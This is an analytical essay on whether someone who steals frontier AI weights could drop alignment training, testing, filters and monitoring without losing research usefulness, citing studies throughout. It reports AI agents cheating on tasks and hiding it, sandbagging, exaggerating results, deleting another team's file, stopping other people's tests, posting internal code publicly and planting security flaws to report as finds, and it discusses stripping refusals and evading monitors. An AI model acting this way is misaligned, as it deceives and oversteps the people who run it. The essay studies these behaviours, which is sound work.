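More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a cheating rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

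To see what these rates would mean for research, let c be the share of runs in which the model cheats and d the share of cheats that a checker catches. If the checker accepts all honest work, the share of accepted results that are false is

$$\frac{c(1-d)}{c(1-d)+(1-c)}$$

The table shows this for 1,000 runs and a checker that catches 90% of cheats. The last column gives the chance that a conclusion based on ten accepted results relies on at least one false result, if the errors are independent.

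| Model | Cheating runs | Cheats accepted | Honest results accepted | False share of accepted results | At least one false in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 0.8 | 992 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80 | 8 | 920 | 0.9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 628 | 63 | 372 | 14% | 79% |

A thief could tolerate the first two rates. At the third rate, a chain of ten results would usually contain a false one. The thief would also need about 2.7 times as many runs as with GPT-6.2 Astra to get the same number of honest results, which is an alignment tax of roughly 170% as Leike measures it.

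The checker may catch fewer than 90% of cheats. METR once searched the same set of runs for cheats using an AI monitor and a manual review of suspiciously high scores. Together the two methods found five cheats, with the monitor catching four and the manual review three. Five cases are far too few to establish a rate, but if the checker caught 80% of cheats, the false share for Gemini 3.8 Flash would rise from 14% to 25%.

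The calculation shows how the cost grows with the cheating rate, but not how often these models would cheat in a thief's laboratory. The scenarios are built to tempt the model with a shortcut, and much ordinary research offers fewer chances to cheat. The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but the range is 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal.

The rates also don't show what happens when someone leaves out alignment training. The models are finished products that have all had some alignment training, and they differ in size, pretraining data, reinforcement learning tasks and much else. Without its alignment training, GPT-6.2 Astra might cheat either more or less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates are most directly useful for assessing a theft of finished weights, because the stolen model keeps its cheating rate. A thief with a base checkpoint has to train the model to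 cheat rarely.

### How training makes a model cheat

Reasoning reinforcement learning, which this thief needs, can teach the model to cheat. In the earlier example of four attempts to fix a failing program, the scores would be the same if the attempt that passed had edited the test and the other three had been honest. On harder problems, such as those in research, cheating will more often be the only way to earn a reward.

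OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. Such a model does good work when the grader can tell good work from bad, so a thief would discover that the model is reward-seeking only on tasks where the grader can't judge the work.

The rest of the training seems to affect how often this happens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that the rate of cheating shows no clear trend with capability, and infers that it depends substantially on how developers train their models, including alignment training. This inference is reasonable, but it again comes from comparing products.

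An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 gives more direct evidence that cheating can lead to other bad behaviour. As Rogero summarises it, models that learned to reward hack during training became drastically more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. All three would hurt an operator relying on the model, although a thief with no interest in safety research might not care about the last. The result doesn't show whether such a model would also sabotage the thief's work on a successor.

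Ordinary RLHF removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A thief might therefore test the model in conversation, find nothing wrong and then use it for long research projects.

Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting", in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it is following instructions, so the training doesn't reward it for disobeying. Its cheating also shows the developer which tasks have faulty checks. The method is worth keeping, but it would add very little time for a thief, because it is public and requires little more than extra text in the training prompts.

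However, it isn't a complete fix. Rogero notes that researchers don't really understand why it works and that those behind it recommend it only alongside other defences. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model may behave well in tests but return to the old behaviour when a trigger appears.

METR warns that penalising a model when a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. It suggests using the monitor to find the exploit and then repairing the scoring function, which is more robust but harder. These repairs could take most of the time a thief spends building a reinforcement learning pipeline from scratch, because somebody has to read the suspicious runs, work out what the model did and fix each task. A thief who stole repaired tasks would avoid much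 of that work.

### Training a model towards good behaviour

OpenAI has tested the opposite approach, rewarding good behaviour directly. For *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote artificial but realistic conversations that put a model under pressure. For example, a model might have to admit uncertainty about a scientific conclusion, or accept a correction halfway through a complicated business decision. They rewarded truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and concern for human welfare, among other traits.

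They mixed a small amount of this material into otherwise standard reinforcement learning. They also trained a comparison model from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation but without the added material. This comparison is much closer than a ranking of products to the experiment a theft assessment needs.

The model trained on the beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered topics such as deception, honesty, reward hacking and harmful advice. Most of these tests differed from the training material in subject, task and grading. Training on health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking and deception in other subjects. If that holds generally, a thief wouldn't need an honesty dataset for every branch of AI research.

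The same result could make it hard for a thief to choose among the traits. A thief who wants truthful reports but doesn't care about human welfare could write a dataset that rewards only truthful reports. But if good behaviour in one area spreads to others, the resulting model may also be less willing to do harm. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model was harder to prompt into harmful behaviour than a comparison model, while prompts asking for helpful health answers worked about equally well on both. Their model also resisted harmful fine-tuning more, but that test compared it with a model that had no reinforcement learning, so the beneficial traits may not be the reason.

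The study does not clearly show how the training affects capability. The model improved on realistic medical conversations graded against criteria written by physicians, which measure useful work as well as good conduct. The other published results, however, cover alignment and safety, not mathematics, programming or research. Together, the results support the claim that a modest amount of training can make a model more honest with its operator, but they do not show whether it then completes more or less research.

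### Can a thief just discard the bad output?

A thief might reply that none of this matters much if the model only gets tasks with checkable answers. The thief can run it many times and keep only the answers that pass.

For a lot of engineering work, a thief can catch a model's cheating by testing what it produces. If they want a faster training routine, they can test and time it on a separate machine that the model can't alter, using inputs the model has never seen. The trick that o3 used would fail immediately. With a check this good, even a model that cheats in most runs mainly wastes computation. METR notes that AI development has firmer measures of success, such as a program's running time or a model's prediction error, than alignment research does. Reward hacking could therefore hold back safety research while doing much less to stop a thief from building a stronger model.

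The thief still has to build the checker and keep it out of the model's reach, and a pass may not show that the model solved the problem itself. Rogero cites an audit by the programming company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a software benchmark. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had looked up a known solution. A new research problem has no known solution to look up, so a thief who chose a model by its benchmark score could find that it does worse at research than the score suggested.

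The model's choice of experiments is much harder to check. Suppose the model proposes a hundred ideas and picks ten for large tests, which is all the thief can run. If it leaves out the best ideas, no test will reveal this, because nobody tests the other ninety. The cause could be poor judgement, a tendency to agree with the thief's favourite theory, or sabotage, and the thief could not tell which from the results of the ten.

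Interpreting results has a similar problem. If an agent tries 20 useless changes to a training recipe, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The agent can report that one and leave out the other 19, which makes the finding false even though the code works and the number is real. The thief can ask for complete records and repeat the winning run with a different random starting point. Repeating the run takes little compute for a small experiment but a great deal for a large one.

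METR has seen failures of this sort in stronger models. For the review described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), on tasks where an agent can't just keep raising a score, agents made critical errors, justified doing an easier version of the task and exaggerated what they had achieved. Some of this is probably lack of ability, but the exaggeration makes the errors harder to find.

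Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. In AISI's tests, models often didn't mention their cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted it too. The institute considers cheating especially dangerous in work where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety and security research.

Discarding a bad result may also be too late if other agents have already seen it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, many of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated too. Most also copied a cheat marked as rejected, but 34% cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating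 neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. A thief who runs many copies together would therefore have to remove cheats from the shared record before other copies read it. Deleting all failed work would be simpler, but then the other copies could not learn from honest failures what not to try.

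The thief can skip much of this training if the work is mostly code with good tests. Skipping it does more harm as the model takes over decisions about what to try and what the results mean. A thief with many skilled researchers can have them make those decisions, but then the number of researchers limits how much research the model can speed up.

A developer could directly measure how much research usefulness a model loses without the measures against cheating and dishonesty. It would train two copies of the base checkpoint with the same reasoning reinforcement learning, one with those measures and one without. Both copies would then work on the same research projects, some with faulty tests or no valid solution. Experts who didn't know which copy had done the work would try to reproduce a sample of the findings. The developer would compare the copies on confirmed findings per hour of chip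 time and per hour of expert time. If the copy without the measures did nearly as well on both, a thief could leave them out and lose little research usefulness.

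## Testing whether safety training can be removed without loss

The strong claim that a thief can't drop any part of alignment without loss is false if refusal training can be separated from the rest. A thief may even gain by leaving it out, because several studies find that safety training makes reasoning models worse at mathematics and science. But models without refusals sometimes flatter their users, contradict themselves or hold back effort, and those faults would hurt a thief too.

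### Three versions of one model

A developer could test this with three versions of the same model: one without safety-specific training, one with it, and one whose refusals were removed after that training. A thief with a base checkpoint must decide whether to do safety training at all, so the relevant comparison is between the first two. A thief with finished weights already has the second version and needs to know how removing its refusals would affect it. Removal may damage the model, and it won't necessarily repair any damage that safety training did to the model's reasoning.

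Each version needs tests of reasoning, instruction following and reliability. The instruction tests should include harmless requests that look dangerous, since a model that refuses those is less useful to anyone. The reliability tests should check for faults that matter in research, such as flattery, false reports and deliberate underperformance. The developer should also train a copy on an equal amount of harmless material as a control, because any extra training can disturb a model. Together, the studies below cover most of these tests, but no single study covers them all.

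For reasoning, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write the effect of safety training as

$$\Delta_r=J_r(\theta_{\text{after}})-J_r(\theta_{\text{before}})$$

where J is the model's average score on ordinary reasoning problems and θ stands for the weights. A model that scores 60% before safety training and 54% after has a Δ of −6 points, which is a safety tax of 6. Sun and colleagues count any improvement as a tax of zero. It is better to report Δ itself, because a positive value would be the negative alignment tax that this whole dispute is about.

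### A mathematical definition of the tax

Subtracting scores shows how much a model lost, but not whether the loss was avoidable. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) tries to define the tax so that researchers could determine this before any training.

While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in certain other directions makes it better at mathematics, programming and so on. The tax rate depends on the angle between them. For a single ability at an angle α to safety, it is

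$$\tau=\cos^2\alpha$$

At a right angle the rate, τ, is 0, and the developer can make the model safer without affecting that ability. Training can only move the model a limited distance, and the share of the possible safety gain that the developer can get without changing the ability is √(1 − τ). At 60 degrees τ is 0.25, so that share is about 87%.

Young distinguishes two reasons an ability might overlap with safety. Some abilities overlap only because many features share a limited number of dimensions. With 40 such abilities and 4,000 dimensions, the expected overlap is 1%, and doubling the dimensions halves it. Other overlaps come from the subject itself and would remain however many dimensions the model had. Young's examples are persuasive writing, which draws on the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry, which includes much of the knowledge needed to make dangerous compounds.

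Calling τ a tax rate is misleading because its size shows only how strongly safety and ability are connected, not whether a gain in one helps or harms the other. Young describes a rate of 1 as the case where any gain in safety requires a loss of ability. But the cosine is squared, so the rate is also 1 when safety and ability point in exactly the same direction, and Young's formula then makes them rise together.

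This drawback is less serious for a theft assessment than it sounds. If τ is close to 0, safety can change in either direction without changing the ability, which is roughly what "separable" means. If τ is close to 1, a thief who changes one will change the other. However, Young reports no experiments, and the theory assumes that safety is a simple direction and that training changes the model only slightly. The theory also describes average behaviour, so it could fail to account for a rare but serious failure.

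### The first measurements on reasoning models

The standard measurement comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open Qwen model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one dataset, every response was a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while the responses in the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning about the request.

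Before safety training, the reasoning model averaged 63.4% across competition mathematics, a broader mathematics test and graduate-level science questions. Training on short refusals lowered the average to 32.5%, below the 40.8% scored by the ordinary Qwen assistant the model was built from. Training on SafeChain lowered it only to 56.3%. But the short refusals improved safety much more. The model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful test questions before safety training, 30.8% after SafeChain and 0.8% after the short refusals.

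Two more reasoning models built on the same Qwen model each lost about 15 points on the science questions after training on the short refusals. After training on SafeChain, one of them lost a single point. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These results come from a very crude procedure. At face value, they mean that a thief who skips safety training keeps between 1 and 31 points of reasoning performance, which would make the training worse than useless to the thief. The researchers trained the models only on safety data, repeating it five times in a run that took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. They had no control group trained on harmless questions with equally short reasoning. A model trained on a thousand examples of brief reasoning may learn to reason briefly about mathematics as well, even if the examples have nothing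 to do with safety. Some of the scores are also rough. The competition test has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 13.3% is a difference of eight correct answers, from twelve to four.

### How far better methods reduce the tax

If the style of the examples causes much of the damage, the same refusals in a different style should do less damage. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Developers usually take safety examples from another model or from human writers, and these can be quite unlike what the model in training would write. Xie and colleagues had the model restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words before learning from it. They kept the original if the restatement rambled or commented on the task instead of doing it.

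They tested s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, on four benchmarks in science, mathematics and general knowledge. Ordinary training on the short refusals cut its average score from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model restated the refusals before training, its score fell only to 48.7%, so the rewording recovered about three quarters of the loss. With the rewording, the average share of safe answers on three safety tests dropped only from 99.5% to 96.3%. With a second dataset the method recovered more than half of the loss, and with a third only about a fifth.

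This result is hard to reconcile with Young's explanation for the large losses in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which is that safety and reasoning compete for the same machinery. The restated examples taught the same refusals but lowered scores much less. Still, every version lost at least 9 points. The tests also allowed only 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and a longer limit might change the gap.

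Xie and colleagues also report that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. They take this to mean that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. The result also suggests that a model needs little training to learn the basic behaviour, so a thief would save little time by skipping that training.

SAVeR² goes further by training on safety and reasoning together. Its developers used reinforcement learning with several separate safety scores, including whether the reasoning assesses the request and whether the answer agrees with that reasoning. They mixed in ordinary problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. At each step, the safety examples call for one change to the weights, g_s, and the reasoning problems call for another, g_r. When the two conflict, the method replaces the safety change with

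$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

which removes only the part of it that opposes reasoning. Suppose there were only two weights, reasoning called for a change of (1, 0) and safety for (−1, 2). The −1 would undo what reasoning needs, so the method drops it and keeps (0, 2). When the two changes don't conflict, the method leaves the safety change alone. The protection is exact only for very small steps, so some loss can still build up over a whole run.

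The table gives average scores in percent. Each study used its own benchmarks, so only the changes are comparable, and those only roughly.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 63.40 | 32.49 | −30.91 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.40 | 56.31 | −7.09 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 | −39.3 |
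| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | The same, restated by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 | −9.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SAVeR² | 45.94 | 47.39 | +1.45 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.50 | 64.82 | −0.68 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SAVeR² | 73.35 | 73.84 | +0.49 |

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as something that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and reports that the remedies known at the time still left a slight loss. Given the SAVeR² averages, "inevitably" looks too strong. But the averages don't establish that safety training improves performance, because the model also trained on ordinary reasoning problems, which may explain the small gains.

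Sun and colleagues write that their method effectively eliminates the tax, which slightly overstates their results. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, though its average score obscures this drop. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 3 points on general knowledge, and the full 671-billion-parameter R1 fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on the same kind of test.

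The safety training reduced the model's usefulness more outside the reasoning benchmarks. In three tests made up of harmless requests that look dangerous, the 7-billion-parameter model originally refused about 5%. The SAVeR² version whose scores appear in the table refused 48%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the rate to 22%, with a small loss of safety. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals because most of their requests don't look dangerous. But a thief working on computer security, for example, would run into them often and would have a good reason to leave the training out.

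### What DeepSeek lost on Chinese questions

DeepSeek's R1, a commercial model, shows the same kind of loss in performance. On Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 66.9% before its final round of reinforcement learning and 63.7% after. The original January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the low score mainly to R1 refusing certain questions after safety training, and says its accuracy would be over 70% without that training.

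The stage-by-stage scores don't confirm the figure of 70%, since none of the saved versions reached it. The final round also rewarded helpfulness and reasoning, so the loss of 3.2 points can't be attributed to safety training alone. A general loss of factual knowledge seems unlikely, because in the same round the score on the English version of the test rose from 24.9% to 30.1% and several other scores improved.

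A model that refuses a test question loses the point but may still be able to answer it correctly. If so, a thief who removes the refusals gets those points back. The losses in Huang and colleagues' experiment look different, because mathematics problems give a model no reason to refuse, and no one has shown that removing refusals would restore the ability to solve them. An evaluator should therefore count refusals and wrong answers separately.

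### Developers make helpful-only versions themselves

Developers make helpful-only versions of their models, without the refusals, which is the most direct evidence that refusals are separable. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes helpful-only versions made for testing, and researchers have studied helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. OpenAI has made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which appears in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and another of o3-mini, a reasoning model.

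Testing a model for dangerous abilities with its refusals removed makes sense only if the removal leaves those abilities in place. If it badly damaged the model, the tests would understate the danger and the developer might release an unsafe model. Anthropic's earlier comparison of a helpful-only assistant with a helpful and harmless one also suggests that removing refusals leaves abilities in place.

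When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can also remove its refusals at very low cost. A thief with finished weights is in the same position as someone who downloads one of these open-weight models, and usually neither has the filters that run outside the model.

None of this shows that a helpful-only model is as good as the original for long research. Tests for dangerous knowledge mostly measure whether the model can produce correct information or complete a defined task. They could miss a model that flatters its operator or quietly performs below its ability.

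### What goes wrong in helpful-only models

OpenAI's own helpful-only GPT-4o had such a flaw. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 7% of the model's answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned before any further training, concentrated in a few narrow areas. The researchers attribute this to the helpful-only training. Further training on harmless human-written data, or on artificial examples of reward hacking, raised the rate to as much as three times the original level.

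The effect of harmless data matters for theft because a thief would probably want to adapt a stolen model to their own work. The researchers didn't investigate this effect further and don't know whether other models behave this way. OpenAI also trained o3-mini to give incorrect information or write insecure code, and found that bad behaviour spread to unrelated subjects. This spread, which researchers call "emergent misalignment", was strongest in a helpful-only version of the model.

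In 2026, researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows AI safety programmes published the most thorough study of these side effects so far. They tested the three helpful-only Claude models named above and two modified Qwen models, and found some fault in all five.

A helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B was the most misaligned. It suggested crimes in answer to innocent questions, and its answers sometimes expressed a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. A modified Qwen3.5 was also somewhat misaligned.

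Flattery was more widespread. Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and both Qwen models tended to agree with users who expressed delusions. A model that learns never to refuse a request may also learn not to question the user's beliefs.

Other models were incoherent. The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B still refused many harmful requests, and when they complied, they often expressed regret if the user asked about it afterwards. The training had changed what these models did without changing the values they expressed. It is unclear how much this inconsistency would affect ordinary research, but it makes a model harder to predict.

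Of these faults, deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", would harm a thief most. The researchers gave the models simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version, and its written reasoning put the goal ahead of accuracy. The ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected its premise, so the gap may partly reflect how well each model spots tests. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary versions, or less.

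These comparisons have a weakness, because the researchers didn't know how the existing models had been trained. So they trained their own helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Simple training against refusals produced many of the same faults, including some misalignment, which generally grew as training went on. As a control, the researchers replaced the data meant to remove refusals with the same amount of harmless data. Those models still refused most harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, so the faults in this experiment came from the training against refusals rather than from fine-tuning in general.

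The same study suggests that a thief with a base checkpoint can't always avoid the problem by never teaching refusals. Some base models that were instruction-tuned only on harmless mathematics followed instructions on other subjects but often refused harmful requests. They had presumably learned to refuse in pretraining, perhaps from conversations with AI assistants posted online. Training these base models not to refuse often led to more misalignment than doing the same to a model that had already had safety training. So a thief who wants no refusals at all may get a worse result from a base checkpoint than from finished weights.

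### Character without harmlessness

Most of these faults were avoidable. The researchers added character training, which teaches a model a consistent account of what kind of assistant it is and how it should behave, in this case as a helpful-only assistant. After this training, the models showed less misalignment and rarely expressed regret about their answers. They also became better at refusing harmful requests when the operator's standing instructions told them to, which most of the existing helpful-only models had failed to do.

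Character training repaired much of these models' behaviour, but they still complied with harmful requests unless told not to, which counts against the strong form of the claim. If the models' good behaviour had depended on harmlessness, a well-behaved helpful-only model should have been impossible, or at least much harder to make. The models seem to need a coherent character, but it doesn't have to include concern for the people the operator might hurt.

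This fits with the findings of Jagadeesh and colleagues, who trained for honesty and concern for others together and saw good behaviour spread from one area to another. When training rewards both, models learn both. The helpful-only study shows that deliberate training can largely separate the two, although its models started from pretrained or safety-trained models that had already learned a good deal about how an assistant behaves.

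Character training also didn't fix everything. The models still often agreed with deluded users, despite training meant to prevent it. The most extensive version of the training made models sandbag more often than the ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones, occasionally even when the test gave them no goal to protect. The models behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first. The researchers had to specify particular behaviours, such as following an operator's restrictions, because a general description alone didn't produce them.

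A thief who removes refusals therefore still has some alignment work to do, and benefits from doing it. This work includes writing down how the model should behave, training it and checking for faults that don't show up on ordinary benchmarks. Refusals can still be removed separately, in the sense that matters for the strong form, as long as the thief does some of this work or accepts the faults. The study measured honesty, consistency and compliance, mostly in short exchanges, so it remains uncertain whether a character-trained helpful-only model completes long research projects as reliably as the original.

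### Knowledge that was never in the model

A thief who removes a model's refusals gets access to the knowledge they blocked. A developer can also keep certain knowledge out of the model by filtering the pretraining data, in which case removing refusals will not expose it.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, working with the research group EleutherAI and AISI, removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text failed to teach them the missing material, and they withstood such training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

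A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, because filtering had removed facts but left general reasoning intact. The models were also small, and a frontier model might infer more of the missing material from related subjects.

Filtering the pretraining data affects thieves equally whether they steal a base checkpoint or the finished weights. It saves them no time, because the developer did the work before pretraining began, and replacing the missing knowledge takes more data and training. Filtering removes most of the model's value to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, but almost none of its value to a state that wants an automated AI researcher. The developer can't guard against that state by filtering out machine learning knowledge, because the model would then be useless for the developer's own research.

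## Which tests, filters and release steps a thief can skip

A thief can skip the developer's tests, filters, monitoring and staged release and still have a model with the same abilities. Skipping these steps rarely puts the thief ahead in research, though, because the developer's staff usually start using a model well before the public can. The thief also misses what the tests and monitoring would have revealed about the model's faults.

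### Tests of dangerous abilities

These tests measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or automate AI research. A computer can score some of them, but others are long trials in which experts work with the model. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the long trials on a helpful-only version from an earlier stage of training, and used automated tests to check that it was about as capable as the final model. Trials like these can overlap with training, so adding up the length of every test would overstate the delay.

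A worrying test result creates more work for the developer. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, concludes that without safeguards the model would count as "high risk" in chemistry and biology. Meta's rules then required it to build safeguards and show that they worked before release. A thief can ignore both the result and the safeguards, and the model will be just as capable.

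The thief does lose a description of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's experts found that Mythos Preview was good at combining published research, but tended to over-engineer, misjudged how complex an experiment needed to be, and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. Anyone planning to use the model for research would want to know that. Meta judged Muse Spark too limited for the long, creative work that could greatly speed up AI development.

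Developers publish many of these findings, so someone who steals a released model can read them. A thief who takes an unreleased model may get it before the developer has published any findings, and then has to run similar tests or learn about the model's weaknesses from failed projects.

### Tests of behaviour

Alignment tests look for deception, cheating, sabotage and unauthorised actions. Their direct cost is small for a frontier developer. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts and spent many hundreds of hours of expert time on the assessment. Even 800 hours would be two weeks' work for ten people. Much of the testing took place during post-training.

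The tests' findings matter more to a thief than their cost. An early version of Mythos Preview sometimes made up steps it had not completed, and knowingly submitted wrong proofs for hard mathematics problems. Anthropic notes that the model's competence made such faults harder to spot. A thief who skipped the tests might therefore trust its reports for longer than a weaker model's.

Anthropic also changed the training several times in response to bad behaviour, most of which it had seen while staff were using the model. A thief who steals the final version benefits from those corrections without doing any testing. But if the thief trains a successor without testing it, they won't know what to correct, and the successor may be less reliable.

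A thief loses less by skipping the tests because they are not fully reliable. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark showed signs of detecting that it was being tested more often than any model the group had examined before. Meta followed up and found evidence that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to launch.

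### Delayed product or defective product?

OpenAI spent about six months on GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and said this work improved the model's factual accuracy as well as its safety. A thief could have saved at most part of that time, because the company was still improving the model. A copy stolen at the start would have done about as well on exams, since RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, but it would have been less accurate and harder to direct. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the time spent on accuracy from the time spent on refusals.

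In the more recent case, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, named two evaluations on which it had done worse than the previous model, one on staying within the scope the user had authorised and one on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

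Both faults found in the tests harm whoever runs the model. If a thief asks for one change to a training program and the model makes three, or makes one change but reports a different one, the thief can't trust the experiment that follows. A thief who took GPT-6.1 Astra in September would have had it before any customer, but with the faults that led OpenAI to hold it back.

The defective model could have been worse than its predecessor on two evaluations and still better at mathematics or programming. A thief who used it only for work with strong automatic checks might reasonably have preferred it. The published accounts don't give the size of the decline, so it is hard to judge how much research a careful operator would have lost.

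GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, roughly a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1, and cheated in less than 1% of runs in Gray Swan's tests. If it was a repaired GPT-6.1, OpenAI got a better product after a short delay. If OpenAI was developing it anyway, the one-month gap is little evidence of how long such a repair takes.

### Filters on requests and answers

A developer can run separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, here harmful and harmless. Another model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

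The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals on ordinary customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Some of the extra refusals were presumably correct, so false refusals probably rose by slightly less.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both drawbacks. Their system first checks every exchange with a test that takes very little computation because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. Only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that takes more computation. When they ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

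The new system needed a fortieth of the computation of the researchers' baseline, a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. That baseline needed about 50% more computation than the older design from 2025, so the new system's saving over the older design is less than fortyfold. If the older design added 23.7% to the model's computation in both studies, the baseline would have added about 36% and the new system about 0.9%. This is only a rough estimate, because the classifiers protected different models in the two studies.

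A developer with 1,000 chips would use about 192 for filtering with the 2025 classifiers, leaving 808 for the model. With the newer system, filtering would take about nine. A thief can skip the filtering and use all 1,000 for the model, which is a noticeable advantage over a developer using the older system but almost none over one using the newer system.

Developing the filters also takes labour. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Testers spent another 1,700 hours attacking the later system. A thief who runs the model privately needs neither the filters nor this testing.

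Leaving out the filters doesn't change the model's ability, and the thief learns little from them that would help with research. The filters in these two studies target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would seldom interrupt someone working on a training recipe. Anthropic can also exempt approved users from the filters on Mythos Preview. The filters therefore do little to slow the developer's own AI research, and leaving them out does little to help a thief catch up with the developer.

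### Monitoring

Developers monitor customers for misuse and their own AI agents for misbehaviour. A thief has no customers and loses nothing by dropping customer monitoring, but dropping agent monitoring is much riskier.

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while using Mythos Preview internally, nearly all involving earlier versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one test running on a server, it stopped every similar test, including other people's. It also posted internal code on a public website against a user's wishes. If a stolen model did the same, it could expose the thief.

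When asked to find security flaws in software, earlier versions of the model occasionally inserted a flaw and then reported it as a discovery. Anthropic saw this only in isolated test environments. This dishonesty would mislead a thief who checked only that the flaw existed, but a record of the model's actions could show where it came from.

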